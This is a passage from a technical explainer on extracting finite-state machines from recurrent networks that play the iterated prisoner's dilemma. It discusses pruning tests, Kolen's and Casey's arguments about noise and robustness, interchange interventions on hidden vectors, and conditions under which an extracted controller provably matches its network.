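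These were deterministic versions of the games, so a sequence of actions that worked once would always work again. Pruning removed much less in tasks with random variation. It left two decision points in CartPole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart, and 230 of 249 in one Lunar Lander machine.

The same test on an extracted grim trigger would redirect the arrow from cooperation to punishment, leaving a machine that always cooperates. Against tit-for-tat, both machines cooperate in every round and score the same, so pruning would delete the punishment branch. Against the earlier equal mix of tit-for-tat players and constant defectors, always cooperating scores lower, so the branch would stay, even though the network responds to defection in the same way in both cases.

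A punishment branch in the extracted machine may have contributed nothing to the network's payoff. But an unchanged score after pruning does not show that the network would tolerate a defection, because the test matches may contain no defections.

### Kolen's objection and Casey's theorem

A more basic worry is that the researcher may create the machine by choosing how to divide up the hidden vectors. Kolen made two arguments for this in *Fool's Gold* (1993).

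Kolen's first argument concerns networks that are sensitive to tiny differences. In one example, a number x becomes 4x(1 − x) at every step. Suppose x is a network's whole memory, and the network cooperates whenever x is below 0.5. Its first eight moves are the same whether x starts at 0.300 or 0.301. In the ninth round, x is about 0.45 from the first start and 0.72 from the second, so the network cooperates only in the first case. Any region that contains both starting values eventually has to split, however small it is. An extracted machine would show this as a random transition, although the network is deterministic.

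Kolen demonstrated the same effect in a network with three recurrent units and no input. A thousand hidden vectors started within 0.01 of a common point. By the seventh step they no longer all gave the same output, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole region that the network visits.

The other argument uses a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks the dot at regular intervals and records only whether it is on the left or the right. This produces a run of rights followed by a run of lefts, with lengths that differ by at most one. Describing the sequences from wheels of all speeds requires comparing two counts of any size, which no finite-state machine can do. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the description needs a still more powerful kind of grammar. The wheel has not changed, so Kolen concludes that the complexity comes from the way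 of observing it.

This second argument is weaker for moves in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, because the game fixes the two outputs, but it applies fully to hidden vectors, which a researcher can divide in endless ways. Kolen also concedes that none of this may matter to an engineer who wants only the machine and will discard the network.

Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues (2000), in *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets*, respond to this criticism with a theorem from Casey (1996), *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*. Casey proved that if a network robustly carries out a finite machine's computation, its hidden vectors must fall into separate regions that correspond to the machine's states. "Robustly" means that the network's output stays correct even if noise of limited size disturbs the hidden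 vector at every step.

To see why noise has this effect, suppose the network plays correctly even when each disturbance shifts its hidden vector by up to ε. Every vector within ε of one it reaches must then lead to the same later play. If two histories call for different later play, the ε-neighbourhoods of their vectors cannot overlap, because a vector in both would have to lead to both kinds of play. A bounded space can hold only finitely many non-overlapping neighbourhoods of this size. If the hidden vector is a single number between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.05, the network can have at most ten states.

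Casey (1998) later repaired the proof of a corollary that noisy networks can perform only finite-state computation, in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*. Maass and Orponen reach a similar conclusion for a wide class of analog systems with arbitrarily small noise, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*.

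The noise must be bounded, however. Carrasco and colleagues cite a result that under unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, recurrent networks cannot carry out some finite-state computations. In grim trigger, for example, a large enough disturbance could erase the stored defection in any round. Tit-for-tat is safer because each new observation replaces the old memory.

Kolen and Casey are both right about the invented one-number network that plays tit-for-two-tats. Its moves stay correct even if its number is off by up to 0.04 in every round, so its three regions are a fact about the network, but the grid with five intervals merged two of them. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues (1995) report in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that Casey also proved the grid method consistent, meaning that a finite number of cells can always cover the regions without ambiguity. The theorem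 does not show how fine the grid must be for a particular network.

The theorem also assumes that the network is robust, which training does not guarantee. Carrasco and colleagues describe a common failure in which the hidden vectors form clear clusters on inputs about as long as those in training, but blur together on longer ones. Even then, extraction often gives the correct machine. A researcher can test a network's robustness by adding a little random noise to the hidden vector in every round of a long match and checking whether the network's moves change.

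Even a robust network may make distinctions that the machine lacks. The network that counts defections satisfies Casey's theorem, because the count varies within the regions. As Tiňo and colleagues point out, one cannot distinguish hidden vectors that lead to the same later play by feeding inputs to a network and reading its outputs. One has to change parts of the hidden vector to find out which ones the network uses.

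### Changing the hidden vector during a match

Interventions of this kind come from research on causal abstraction by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, among others. In an interchange intervention, researchers run a network on two inputs, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as a simpler causal model predicts. Here the simpler model is the extracted machine.

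There are two basic tests. One replaces the hidden vector with another that has the same code, which should leave all later play unchanged. The other moves the vector from a punishing code to a cooperating one, or the reverse, and play should then follow the table's entries for the new state. Researchers should run both tests in the original network, because in a network with an inserted bottleneck the code already determines what follows, and the results would mostly repeat the table.

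The next table gives the expected moves over four rounds, starting with the round in which the change takes effect. The networks observe only the partner's moves, and the partner cooperates in all four rounds. In the rows that start from punishment, the partner defected in the round just before these four.

| Change to the hidden vector | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing, no change | DCCC | DDDD |
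| Punishing, replaced by another punishing vector | DCCC | DDDD |
| Punishing, moved to cooperating | CCCC | CCCC |
| Cooperating, no change | CCCC | CCCC |
| Cooperating, moved to punishing | DCCC | DDDD |

For tit-for-tat, the intervention affects only one move, because the partner's next move determines the next state. The effect lasts longer for grim trigger, which would normally defect for the rest of the match after the partner defects once. Moving the vector to the cooperating code makes the network cooperate again until the partner's next defection. The partner's moves should follow a script, because a partner that reacted to the changed move would make the later rounds hard to interpret.

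Replacing the whole hidden vector with one from another match tests less than it appears to. The vector is all that the network carries forward, so after the swap the network will play exactly as it would have played in the other match. The test therefore only compares the network's play after two different histories, which a researcher can do without altering the network. All three tit-for-tat networks described at the start of this section would pass.

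Changing part of the vector distinguishes the networks. In the network that counts defections, swapping the first number reverses the next move, while swapping the count has no effect. In the network with a clock, changing only the clock makes it read the partner's move from the round before last. If the partner defected and then cooperated, the network then defects, which the two-state machine cannot account for. The reset test could not reveal this difference in storage because it removes all earlier memory at once.

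In a trained network, the relevant information may be spread over many units, so one option is to average the hidden vectors for each code and shift a vector along the difference between the averages. But the shifted vector may not arise from any history, and the network's response to it could then be arbitrary. Shifts of the same size in random directions provide a comparison. If they change the network's moves just as often, the result is weak evidence about the punishment state.

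A network that also observes its own moves needs another check, because it could use its last move, rather than its hidden vector, to track whether its partner has defected. Suppose a researcher moves a grim-trigger network from the punishing to the cooperating code, but gives it an observation in which it defected and its partner cooperated. The network will cooperate in the next round if it stores the partner's defection in its hidden vector and ignores its own last move, but it will go back to defecting if it relies on that move. Nobody seems to have published these tests for a recurrent network trained by reward on this game.

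### When an extracted controller provably matches its network

Interventions can test only a limited number of cases. *Differentiable Exact Learning* gives conditions under which an extracted controller takes the same actions as its network on every valid input, however long. The paper's networks learn procedures such as addition from an expert's recorded actions, and carry them out by reading and writing symbols on a grid.

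One result uses networks built to make extraction easy. The hidden vector holds a probability for each candidate state, and the weights are probabilities of moving to each state or taking each action. After ordinary training, a growing penalty pushes these probabilities towards 0 or 1. Taking the most likely next state and action then gives a deterministic machine.

The condition, called bounded leakage, compares the hidden vector hₜ with a vector e that has a 1 for the machine's current state and 0 everywhere else. The leakage is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The network and the machine always act alike if the leakage never exceeds some ε, for any valid input and at any time, and

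μ > ε + 2ρ

Here μ is the correct action's smallest lead over any other action when the hidden vector is exactly e, and ρ is the largest rounding error in an action's score. Leakage can reduce the lead by at most ε and rounding by at most 2ρ, because rounding may lower the correct action's score and raise the other's.

Suppose a two-state machine gives C a probability of 0.95 in its cooperating state and 0.05 in its defecting state, so μ is 0.9. If the hidden vector is (0.8, 0.2) when the machine's state is (1, 0), the leakage is 0.4. The network's probability of C is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, and its lead over D is 0.54. The bound guaranteed a lead of at least 0.5, so C is still the most likely move.

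Bounded leakage keeps the network's hidden vector close to the unminimized machine's current state at every step. It therefore shows that this machine matches the network internally as well as in its moves, whereas agreement in moves alone doesn't show an internal match.

A second result covers machines built by grouping nearby hidden vectors. It requires graph stability, which means that adding any further valid run of the network changes nothing in the extracted graph except the names of its states. In the five tasks tested, the graph stopped changing after between 4 and 1,870 sampled runs. The penalty in the other method brought the largest probability in every group of weights above 0.9999997. But *Differentiable Exact Learning* states that finite tests prove neither assumption. Small errors could still build up over a long run even when the weights are nearly certain.

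An ordinary policy trained by reward does not meet the bounded-leakage condition as stated. The hidden vector of a GRU is not a list of probabilities over states, so its distance from the machine's state is undefined until someone chooses a vector to represent that state. The result also assumes that the network always takes its highest-scoring action, but many policies for this game sample their moves from a probability distribution. Graph stability could apply to a GRU that chooses its moves deterministically, but a researcher would have to prove it for every history.

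One could train a probability-based network to imitate such a policy. If its leakage stayed within the bound, the extracted machine would match the network's play and memory, but the original policy might still store its record of defections in another form.
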